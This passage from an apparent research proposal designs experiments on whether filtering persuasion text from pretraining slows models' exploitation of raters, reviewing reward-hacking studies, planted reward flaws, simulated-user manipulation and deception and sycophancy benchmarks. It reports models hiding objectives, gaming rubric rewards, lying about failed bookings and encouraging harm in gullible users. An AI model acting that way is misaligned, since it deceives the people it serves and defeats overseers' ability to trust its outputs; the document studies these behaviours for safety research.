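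The remaining check measures how much fine-tuning on persuasion text the filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as the unfiltered model. A model that has the knowledge but doesn't show it should catch up faster than one that never had it. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with medical text, a filtered model of about one billion parameters caught up after only 100,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of biology text. These counts are only comparable within a study, because the two studies used different text, models and fine-tuning methods, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that restored each model fastest.

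If the low figure of 100,000 tokens were enough for persuasion, a four-billion-token fine-tuning set could undo the filter even if only 0.0025% of it were persuasion text. But predicting medical papers well depends partly on learning their style, which a model could do without recovering much medical knowledge. The experimenter should therefore repeat the technique questions during this fine-tuning.

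A model that passes all these checks can still use what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Many reading passages are stories in which characters persuade one another, and these could teach a filtered model a tactic during feedback training. All the arms would read the same stories, so this would tend to shrink $D$.

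### Cheaper substitutes for pretraining

Continued pretraining starts from a finished model and trains it further on altered text. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) used it to study how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. The researchers suspected that this ability comes from pairs of similar phrases in the same document, so they replaced the last token of the second phrase in each pair with a random one. They used random tokens because skipping the originals would have left the existing ability in place. Likewise, further training on filtered text would do little to remove what a finished model has already learned about persuasion. Training it on scrambled sales letters would teach it to handle persuasion badly, but would not make it equivalent to a model that had never read any.

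Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal activity becomes meaningless on the unwanted text but stays the same on other text. As described earlier, further training can quickly bring the knowledge back, even when the training text is unrelated to the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a related method, circuit breaking, to scramble their model's processing of dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly undid the scrambling but had no effect on their filtered models.

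Gradient routing is a better substitute because it acts during pretraining. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which determines how to adjust each of the model's parameters. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added spare neurons to a small model, steered the gradients from chosen text towards those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. The chosen text was children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When the researchers labelled only some of these stories, the method removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones did. Once the spare neurons specialise in a subject, they also take in much of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it, which the researchers call absorption. That would be valuable for persuasion, since any classifier will miss a lot of the relevant text.

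The method is hard to tune, and routing more text did more damage to the model's other abilities. In a model with 700 million parameters, deleting the region meant to hold virology initially hurt prediction of ordinary web text even more than prediction of virology. Brief further training on ordinary text fixed most of this. Absorption can also spread too far. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California", the same part of the model came to represent Oregon, Texas and Florida as well. Routing sales letters might similarly capture ordinary argument, which a persuasion filter is supposed to leave intact.

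Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network and lets labelled text update only that part. When they hid the labels of 144 million tokens of Spanish in a small bilingual model, the rest of the network learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Masking needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. They tested it only on models of up to 254 million parameters.

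The table shows how many tokens of the removed subject each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on it.

| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 million |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
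| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

Unlike filtering, gradient masking produces both models from a single training run, one with the reserved part of the network and one without it. The two therefore share the same initial weights and document order, which removes much of the random variation from the comparison and makes masking a good choice for a pilot study. But the complete model was trained in an unusual way and the other had part of its network removed, so any result would still need to be confirmed with models pretrained from scratch.

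Suppression, in the last row, is a stronger treatment than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained a model on filtered text and, every 50 steps, took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This also harmed its biology answers somewhat more than filtering did. A model trained this way to suppress persuasion text would no longer show what filtering alone achieves, but it would be a useful fifth arm if the filtered model kept relearning persuasion from its later data. If raters accepted just as many wrong answers from a model that persistently resisted relearning persuasion, the reward account would be much harder to dispute.

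## Can planted weaknesses stand in for human raters?

Experimenters can use planted weaknesses to test whether filtering makes a model slower to find a way to exploit its rater, but not to measure how many real people the model would then fool. A planted weakness is a known flaw that an experimenter builds into a reward model or simulated rater. Suppose the rater is a program that approves every correct answer and any wrong answer that contains flattery. Each flattering wrong answer is then an exploitation, and a script can count these at every step of training. A human study might need people to judge thousands of answers from each model, and as many again for every repeat run.

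Nobody appears to have trained filtered and unfiltered models against planted weaknesses. But researchers have given models false beliefs about their raters, built known flaws into rewards, and trained models on simulated users' ratings.

### Fifty-two invented preferences

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover its hidden objective. The biases were arbitrary. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to responses that wrote numbers with a decimal place, and lower scores to health advice that suggested seeing a doctor.

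Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents describing the biases. They then had it write several answers to each prompt, sometimes with instructions to maximise its reward, and used a classifier to count the biases each answer applied. Finally, they used preference optimisation to train the model to favour answers that applied more of the biases.

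Like Marks and colleagues, they kept five biases out of this second stage, including reward models' preference for Spanish answers that contain a colour word. The model began exploiting the held-out biases more often too, although it had only read about them. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than it had before the second stage. They suspect that some of the imitated answers didn't use those biases where they could have, which taught the model not to use them.

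The model was given beliefs about reward models' biases, but no reward model needed to have those biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes them as false beliefs about what reward models prefer. The replication supports one claim of the corpus account, that a model can read about a rater's weakness and later exploit it without practising that particular tactic. But the documents stated each weakness outright, whereas a psychology textbook doesn't state the weaknesses of the raters of a reading task.

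In a test of filtering, documents like these would give the model back the kind of knowledge that the filter had removed. The flaw has to be in the reward instead, and the model has to discover it from the scores its answers receive. Sheshadri and colleagues' classifier rewarded the use of biases, but their model had already read the list of them.

### Building the flaw into the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in this way. One language model graded each answer normally, giving a quality score $Q$, and another checked for a chosen feature. The reward was

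$$R=Q+\alpha b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$, the size of the bonus, was 0.5. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Because the researchers recorded $Q$ separately, they could see when the reward kept rising but quality didn't.

The trained model, Qwen3-4B, exploited the flaw in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the format at 301 and self-praise at 478, but it never exploited the blessings. It exploited features sooner when they tended to accompany good answers early in training. Use of the format also spread slowly once the model had found it, perhaps because the format was hard to produce. When told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for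 the other features.

This model had no persuasion filter, yet it took four times as long to exploit self-praise as to exploit a few favoured words. An experimenter who saw the same gap in a filtered model might wrongly attribute it to the filter. It is more useful to compare filtered and unfiltered models on the same flaw.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what determines which flaw a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick, they multiplied $p$, the share of the model's answers that used it before training, by $f$, the chance that the judge would accept it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the trick with the highest product. Ranking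 the tricks by $f$ alone identified the first one in six runs, and ranking them by $p$ alone identified it in two.

The time before exploitation took hold was roughly

$$T\approx\frac{C}{N\,p\,f},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers sampled per training step and $C$ is the number of rewarded examples the model needs. In these runs $C$ was between 234 and 804. Suppose that it is 400, that $N$ is 256 and that the judge accepts a trick 60% of the time. A trick that appears in 2% of answers takes hold after about 130 steps. If a filter cuts its share to 0.5%, it takes about 520, and an experimenter who stopped at step 300 would think the filter had prevented the exploitation altogether. Real runs tend to be faster than the formula implies, because a trick becomes more common as training reinforces it.

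This supports the corpus account's assumption that making a tactic rarer delays its exploitation. But the tricks had nothing to do with persuasion, and a direct test of whether a higher starting dose made exploitation more likely narrowly missed statistical significance. The tricks were so rare that the researchers had to add them to the fine-tuning data. Without those additions, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. A filtering study can't add flattery in the same way, because that would put back what the filter removed. It needs tactics that the unfiltered model already uses occasionally.

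In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give a reason not to rely on starting rates alone. In 325 training runs on programming problems, they recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's answers cheated. Some models that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem also changed the timing. Lyu and colleagues' formula may therefore be better at ranking the tricks available to one model than at comparing two models, as a filtering study must. Measuring how often each model flatters before feedback training is useful, but doesn't replace the training run.

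### Simulated users

A simulated user is less artificial than a fixed bonus, because its weaknesses emerge from a language model playing a person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from such users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
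| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as steal or gamble, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings after a good experience with it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

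The simulated users scored replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to make the former more likely and the latter less likely. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. Although the original model had been through safety training and behaved well in most settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

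At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users preferred sound advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, and vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and continued to treat the others properly. Paid raters are usually harder to target like this, because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

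Standard tests often failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and any differences disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved some test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. A filtering study should therefore count exploitation on new prompts of the same kind as those used in feedback training.

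Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. A persuasion filter could have a similar effect if it removed one tactic and the reward still favoured others.

A follow-up replaced the signs of gullibility in the profiles with favourite colours. Users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement, while users who liked blue didn't. The model learned whom to encourage faster than it had with the original profiles, perhaps because describing a user as gullible had made it behave more cautiously. It evidently didn't need knowledge of gullibility to identify the users it could exploit. The cue was arbitrary, but the behaviour the model learned was still encouragement, which pleases real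 people too.

Gains with simulated raters can carry over to humans. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In the sales task, simulated customers preferred one trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in about 56% of comparisons. People also chose the trained model's pitches 56% of the time, in 520 of 925 cases. However, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product only rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, so deception can't account for much of the improvement. The close match shows that simulated customers can predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that they can predict which pitches fool people.

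### Crossing the filter with the flaw

If the corpus account is right, removing persuasion text should slow a model's discovery of weaknesses that people really have, such as trusting a confident tone, enjoying flattery or deferring to a false authority, but not its discovery of an arbitrary weakness that such text doesn't cover, such as a preference for colour words in Spanish answers. Planted weaknesses make this prediction fairly easy to test.

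The proposed design trains both filtered and unfiltered models against human-like and arbitrary flaws, with a separate training run for each combination of model and flaw. For the reading task, the rater could be a program that approves every correct answer, approves a wrong answer 80% of the time if it contains the favoured feature, and rejects all other wrong answers. An honest model can then earn full reward, and a model gains nothing by adding flattery to a correct answer.

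The arbitrary flaw controls for general differences between the models. If the filtered model takes longer to exploit flattery but finds the colour word just as quickly, generally slower learning can't explain the delay. The random-removal arm described earlier would help show whether removing any similar text has the same effect.

For this comparison to work, the two kinds of flaw should be as alike as possible in other respects. The unfiltered model should use both features about equally often before feedback training and be able to produce both reliably when asked. If the colour-word flaw applies only to Spanish answers, the flattery flaw should be tested in Spanish as well. Adverts often mention colours, so a persuasion filter might make colour words rarer. The experimenter should so check how common each arbitrary feature is in the removed text, and have several others ready, such as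 unnecessary decimal places.

Question difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the original model rarely solved. On those, a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so it received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on easy problems. If the filtered model is worse at reading, it will find more of the questions hard and may learn both tricks sooner. To control for this, the experimenter could choose questions that both models answer correctly at the same rate before training.

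Researchers should use a small human study to decide which planted weaknesses count as human-like. People would judge wrong answers with and without each feature, such as flattery, under the usual time limit. If flattery doesn't make them accept more wrong answers to reading questions, those raters don't have that weakness, even if textbooks on influence recommend flattery.

### Measuring a delay

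The main measure is the number of training steps before the model first exploits the flaw. Lyu and colleagues' definition would work here. They tested the model every ten steps and said exploitation had begun when the share of answers that were wrong, used the trick and fooled the judge was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests. If a run ends before this happens, the experimenter should record that exploitation hadn't begun by the last step, because dropping the run would leave out a case where the filter worked best.

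Let $T_{U,h}$ and $T_{F,h}$ be the times for the unfiltered and filtered models to exploit a human-like flaw, and $T_{U,a}$ and $T_{F,a}$ their times for an arbitrary one. The delay specific to human-like flaws is

$$S=\frac{T_{F,h}/T_{U,h}}{T_{F,a}/T_{U,a}}.$$

The table gives some invented results.

| Human-like flaw, unfiltered and filtered | Arbitrary flaw, unfiltered and filtered | $S$ | Likeliest explanation |
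|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 steps | 100 and 100 steps | 2 | Persuasion text helps the model find human-like flaws |
| 100 and 200 steps | 100 and 200 steps | 1 | The filtered model is slower to find any flaw |
| 100 and 100 steps | 100 and 100 steps | 1 | Persuasion text makes no difference, or the filter missed too much of it |
| 100 and 100 steps | 100 and 200 steps | 0.5 | The filter made the arbitrary feature rarer |

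Small delays will be hard to detect. When Deng and colleagues divided ten repeat runs of the same training recipe into two groups of five, the median times to widespread cheating differed by about 24% on average. A ratio built from four such medians would be noisier. But feedback training takes much less compute than pretraining, so an experimenter could run dozens of repeats for each pretrained model. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs, on models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 28 GPU-hours each.

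The final rate is the share of answers that exploit the flaw at the end of training. If the filtered model starts exploiting the flaw later but reaches the same rate, the filter has only delayed the exploitation. That may still help a developer who trains briefly, but a short delay is also consistent with the reward account.

The third measure compares models that have moved equally far from their starting points, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. To calculate it, the experimenter samples answers from the trained model and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become since training began. A filtered model that only changes more slowly will exploit the flaw less at step 200, but not at an equal distance. If it still exploits the flaw less at an equal distance, the tactic itself is probably harder for it to learn.

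For example, raising the share of answers containing a tactic from $p$ to $q$ requires a divergence of at least

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Raising the rate of flattery from 2% to 50% moves a model at least 1.27 units from its starting point, and raising it from 0.5% to 50% moves it at least 1.96. If the filter has made flattery rarer, the filtered model must move further to flatter equally often. The measure is imperfect because learning to answer the questions correctly also moves a model away from its starting point, so the experimenter should report accuracy at the same distance.

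### How planted flaws differ from real ones

A language model playing a gullible person draws on text about gullible people in its training data. In three of Williams and colleagues' four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct both played the users and was the starting point for training. An unfiltered model may start with the same assumptions about what sways people as its simulated rater, while a filtered one has to learn them by trial and error. If those assumptions don't hold for real raters, the experiment will exaggerate the benefit of filtering. A fixed rule can replace the model as the rater, but the experimenter could introduce the same bias by choosing the rule's flaws from a textbook on persuasion.

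Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because they usually apply to every prompt. When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions containing a user's mistaken belief, agreeing with the belief scored higher on average than correcting it for only about 30–40% of prompts. Models can fail to learn patterns that aren't consistent enough. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), models learned to use a search tool in response to an irrelevant cue when at least 80% of the training examples with that cue involved searching, but mostly did not at 70% or below. That threshold may not apply to flattery, but it suggests planting each flaw at several levels of consistency.

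Real flaws can also be less obvious than flattery. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against language-model judges without planting any weaknesses. At regular intervals, they measured the share of requirements newly marked as met where three stronger models all rejected the judge's mark. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement or just touched on the right topic. A model can exploit that by writing something vaguely relevant, and no persuasion filter would prevent it from doing so.

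The arbitrary weaknesses in the design, such as a preference for colour words, resemble some real flaws. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing. A filter that slowed the exploitation of human-like flaws alone would leave such a model open to exploitation.

A fixed rule also can't measure how well a tactic works. It rewards a clumsy compliment as much as a skilful one, so it shows how often the model flatters but not how convincing the flattery is. If filtering mainly makes persuasion clumsier, the crossed experiment could show no delay even though the filtered model would fool people less often. To check for this, the experimenter would have people judge a sample of wrong answers from the filtered and unfiltered models at the end of training.

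## Which persuasion, deception and sycophancy tests measure rater exploitation?

The only direct way to measure rater exploitation is to have people judge outputs whose correctness the experimenter already knows. Most published tests of persuasion, deception and sycophancy measure something else, and a filter could improve a model's scores on all of those without making the model any less able to fool its raters. The table sorts the tests by what they measure and shows how each would treat the answer that convinced a hurried rater that the Belphins were aliens.

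| What the test observes | What counts | The Belphin answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at manipulation | Outputs that use a listed technique, such as false urgency | Probably missed, since it used quotations and a confident tone |
| Changes in belief | People whose opinions move towards the model's side | Counted, but so is a good argument for a right answer |
| False statements against the model's own knowledge | Statements that contradict what the model says when nothing is pushing it to lie | Missed if the model had no idea what Belphins were |
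| Agreement with a user's error | Replies that adopt a user's mistaken view | Missed, since the rater had expressed no view |
| Approval of wrong outputs | Wrong outputs that raters accept as correct | Counted |

### Ten thousand participants

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study to measure both manipulation attempts and changes in belief. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their support for a policy proposal, their split of a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or their preference between two invented food supplements.

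About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with the chatbot for at least five turns, without knowing that it had been instructed to move them in a particular direction. The instructions in the steered condition told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, while those in the unsteered condition set the same goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their position again and had two chances to act on it. They could make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and they could give up or risk some of their bonus payment.

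A belief "flipped" if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. It was "strengthened" if someone who already leaned the model's way, or was neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to the cards, so 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards. The steered condition comes first in each pair.

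| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects in finance were large. Of the people who started on the other side, 65% switched after talking to the steered chatbot, compared with 35% after reading the cards. Effects on behaviour were smaller, and several could be due to chance. In health, the unsteered chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, possibly because the health cards, which Akbulut and colleagues presented as focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons,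 so if a filtering study changed its pool of raters halfway through, researchers could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the filter.

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every chatbot response in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on the person's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of steered responses and 8.8% of unsteered ones, but the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they changed policy beliefs or behaviour. Beliefs strengthened for 56% of eligible participants in the steered condition and 55% in the unsteered one. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about five points,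 so a modest effect remains possible.

Steering did help in some other cases, strengthening more beliefs in finance and flipping more in health, where the researchers did not count cues. Individual cues also had mixed associations with the outcomes. Beliefs changed less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they examined. A model may also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

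The unsteered chatbot used manipulative cues at a 71% lower rate than the steered one, but this had no clear effect on what people came to believe about policy. A persuasion filter that achieved the same reduction might therefore look very successful without clearly changing the model's effect on beliefs. The comparison with a filter isn't exact, because the unsteered model still had all its knowledge of persuasion and could replace the cues with better arguments. A filtered model might have fewer alternatives, but it would still have facts, and the research on political persuasion described earlier suggests that facts account for much of the persuasive effect.

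### Counting attempts and measuring beliefs

Cue counts are easy to compute, but they depend heavily on the list of cues. None of the eight cues covers an invented statistic or a quotation that doesn't support the claim, the tactics that misled raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A model that relied on those tactics would have a propensity score of zero. A filter aimed at sales manuals and scam letters would mostly remove the vocabulary of urgency, guilt and fear, so a cue count would exaggerate the filter's effect.

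A propensity score from simulated conversations also can't be compared with one from conversations with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing a participant, the share of responses with a cue rose to 64.5% in the steered condition and 22.3% in the unsteered one.

Other tests in this family don't involve human participants. DarkBench checks single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. PersuSafety uses multi-turn conversations to test whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. A filtered model could do well on PersuSafety by refusing more often or by not understanding the task. Neither would protect a rater, since nobody asks the model to manipulate anyone during feedback training.

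Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more demanding test, in which a model runs a covert social media influence campaign over several simulated weeks. A version of the model with reduced safety training scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 in a voter-suppression scenario and 28.5 in one about inflaming social divisions. Anthropic considers the test saturated and the result inconclusive, partly because other copies of Claude played the campaign's targets. The models in a filtering study would probably have a few billion parameters and be unable to run a campaign at all, so the filtered and unfiltered models would both score near the bottom for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

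Belief-change studies are not at risk of saturation, but few of them are comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their outcome measures differed in how closely they tracked actual behaviour. More fundamentally, these studies usually concern questions without a right answer, so nobody can say whether a participant who came to support a policy was misled. A change in belief may reflect honest persuasion as well as manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. A model's score would fall whether a filter removed only its manipulative skill or made it argue badly for everything.

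### Saying what the model knows to be false

The best-known test of deception, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), separates lying from being wrong. The tester first asks a model questions to find out what it treats as true, then pressures it to say something else, for instance with a system prompt telling it to promote a false claim. The response counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answers. The benchmark has more than 1,500 scenarios, of which 1,000 are public.

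Many open models still have room to improve on MASK. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it compared. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.6%, and researchers raised this to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. Some commercial models have less room to improve. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had the same high honesty rate as two earlier Claude models.

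Claude Mythos 5.1 scored lower on MASK than other recent Claude models because, Anthropic found, it was more willing to follow system prompts asking for conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but treated the requests as low-harm. So a MASK score can change because a model has become more or less obedient, without any change in how it treats someone who wants a correct answer. Anthropic also counts a response as honest if it doesn't contradict the model's stated belief, so a refusal passes. A filtered model that declined to write propaganda because it had seen so little of it would therefore appear more honest.

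Exploitation can also occur without a lie in this sense. In the disputed reading experiment, the model usually couldn't determine the answer, so it could invent convincing evidence without contradicting any belief. A model that misread the passage and argued well for its wrong answer would pass MASK too.

A low honesty score also doesn't show that a model is good at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the hidden impostor in a social game, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

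Two other deception tests use simulated situations. DeceptionBench examines models' reasoning in scenarios about health care, economics and social life, while OpenDeception has models talk to one another. Tests for deceptive reasoning suit a model that plans to deceive, but may miss one that has only learned a misleading style of argument from feedback training.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

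Several sycophancy tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer. In SycophancyEval, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes it, the user objects after the model answers a general-knowledge question correctly, saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The score is how often the model reverses itself. SycEval uses four increasingly forceful objections, ranging from plain disagreement to an objection backed by a citation. SYCON Bench continues the pressure over several turns and records how quickly the model gives in and how often it changes position.

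ELEPHANT measures a broader behavior called social sycophancy. A model judge reads replies to thousands of requests for advice and marks whether each one validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Another part of the test uses 1,591 pairs of posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each pair describes one quarrel from both sides, and the tested model counts as sycophantic if it tells both parties they did nothing wrong.

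These tests can disagree about the same model. Yang and colleagues measured Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning and again at the end of its training:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval, correct answers abandoned | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Agreement with users' stated opinions | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT, average of four scores | 74.5% | 74.0% |

Later training made the model less sycophantic, more sycophantic or neither, depending on the test. An experimenter who chose a test after seeing the results could therefore support almost any conclusion about the effect of filtering the training data.

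The opinion test is also close to its ceiling. All three finished models in the study agreed with the user 91% to 94% of the time. A filter could still lower that score, but feedback training has little room to raise it in an unfiltered model. The test is therefore poorly suited to comparing how much feedback training raises the score in filtered and unfiltered models.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which models asked only "are you sure?" reversed 46% of their answers, on average, across ten models and seven tasks. In another study it cites, the amount of sycophancy depended on whether the user's view was phrased as a question or an assertion. Tests of abandoned answers include only questions a model first got right. If filtering changes a model's accuracy, the filtered and unfiltered models will be tested on different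 questions.

A filtered model might also score lower because its tone is colder. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies slightly more often. A model trained on fewer sympathetic letters and advice columns might validate users less often on ELEPHANT but still mislead a rater who only wanted to know what happened in a story. Tests can also miss an increase in manipulation. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate simulated users but often scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy tests.

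### Judges with the same blind spots

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, which may miss the same things as a person with three minutes to judge a 5,000-token passage. *OSReward* (2026) examined models that judge whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' mistakes were false positives, meaning they accepted failed work. On tasks longer than 16 steps, the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots and couldn't confirm what had happened earlier.

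Strong judges may have the most trouble spotting wrong answers from strong models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) showed models wrong answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The models were good at spotting those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But two frontier models shown wrong answers like those they produce themselves did only somewhat better than chance, scoring between 0.592 and 0.639. The paper presents this as motivation for further work rather than as a result. If it holds up, a judge from the same family as the model under test would be particularly bad for measuring exploitation.

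There has been little to calibrate manipulation judges against. Akbulut and colleagues' judge classified 94.8% of clear cases correctly, but agreed with human labels on only 57.3% of difficult ones. Errors in the human labels may explain part of the disagreement, since in a small comparison experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople, though agreement was poor in both cases. A judge that recognises blatant threats but misses subtle misdirection would make a filtered model look less manipulative than it is if the model's remaining tactics were all subtle.

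A judge's outright preference for certain models seems a smaller worry. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour more leniently when told the transcript came from Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. Not telling the judge which model wrote each output removes that cue.

Gold labels can also be wrong or too narrow. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and checked whether model judges flagged the answers that repeated them. The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted claim, which looked like false alarms. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had flagged a different error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. Similarly, a rater who rejects a correct answer because its supporting argument includes an invented statistic hasn't really made a mistake. Experimenters therefore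 need one gold label for the answer and another for the evidence behind it.

### One primary outcome and three supporting measures

A filtering study needs few tests if the experimenter chooses the main one in advance. If the filter has no effect and the study reports ten independent outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | How to score it | Role |
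|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct within a realistic time limit | Primary outcome |
| Propensity | Share of the same outputs that contain invented evidence, misleading quotations or one of the eight cues | Shows whether the model's tactics changed |
| Efficacy | Change in raters' confidence after they read an argument for an assigned answer | Shows whether its arguments became weaker |
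| Sycophancy | Share of replies that endorse a wrong answer the user has already given | Shows whether it became less agreeable |

The primary outcome uses human raters who don't know which model wrote each output. The experimenter should set the time limit by measuring how long paid raters normally spend on such judgements. Giving a separate group three times as long would show whether the outputs mislead only people in a hurry.

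Raters also need a way to catch the errors, such as the full passage or the ability to run a program. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether an AI system had followed its instructions. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. A task this hard can't distinguish a manipulative model from an honest one, because raters would do badly with both.

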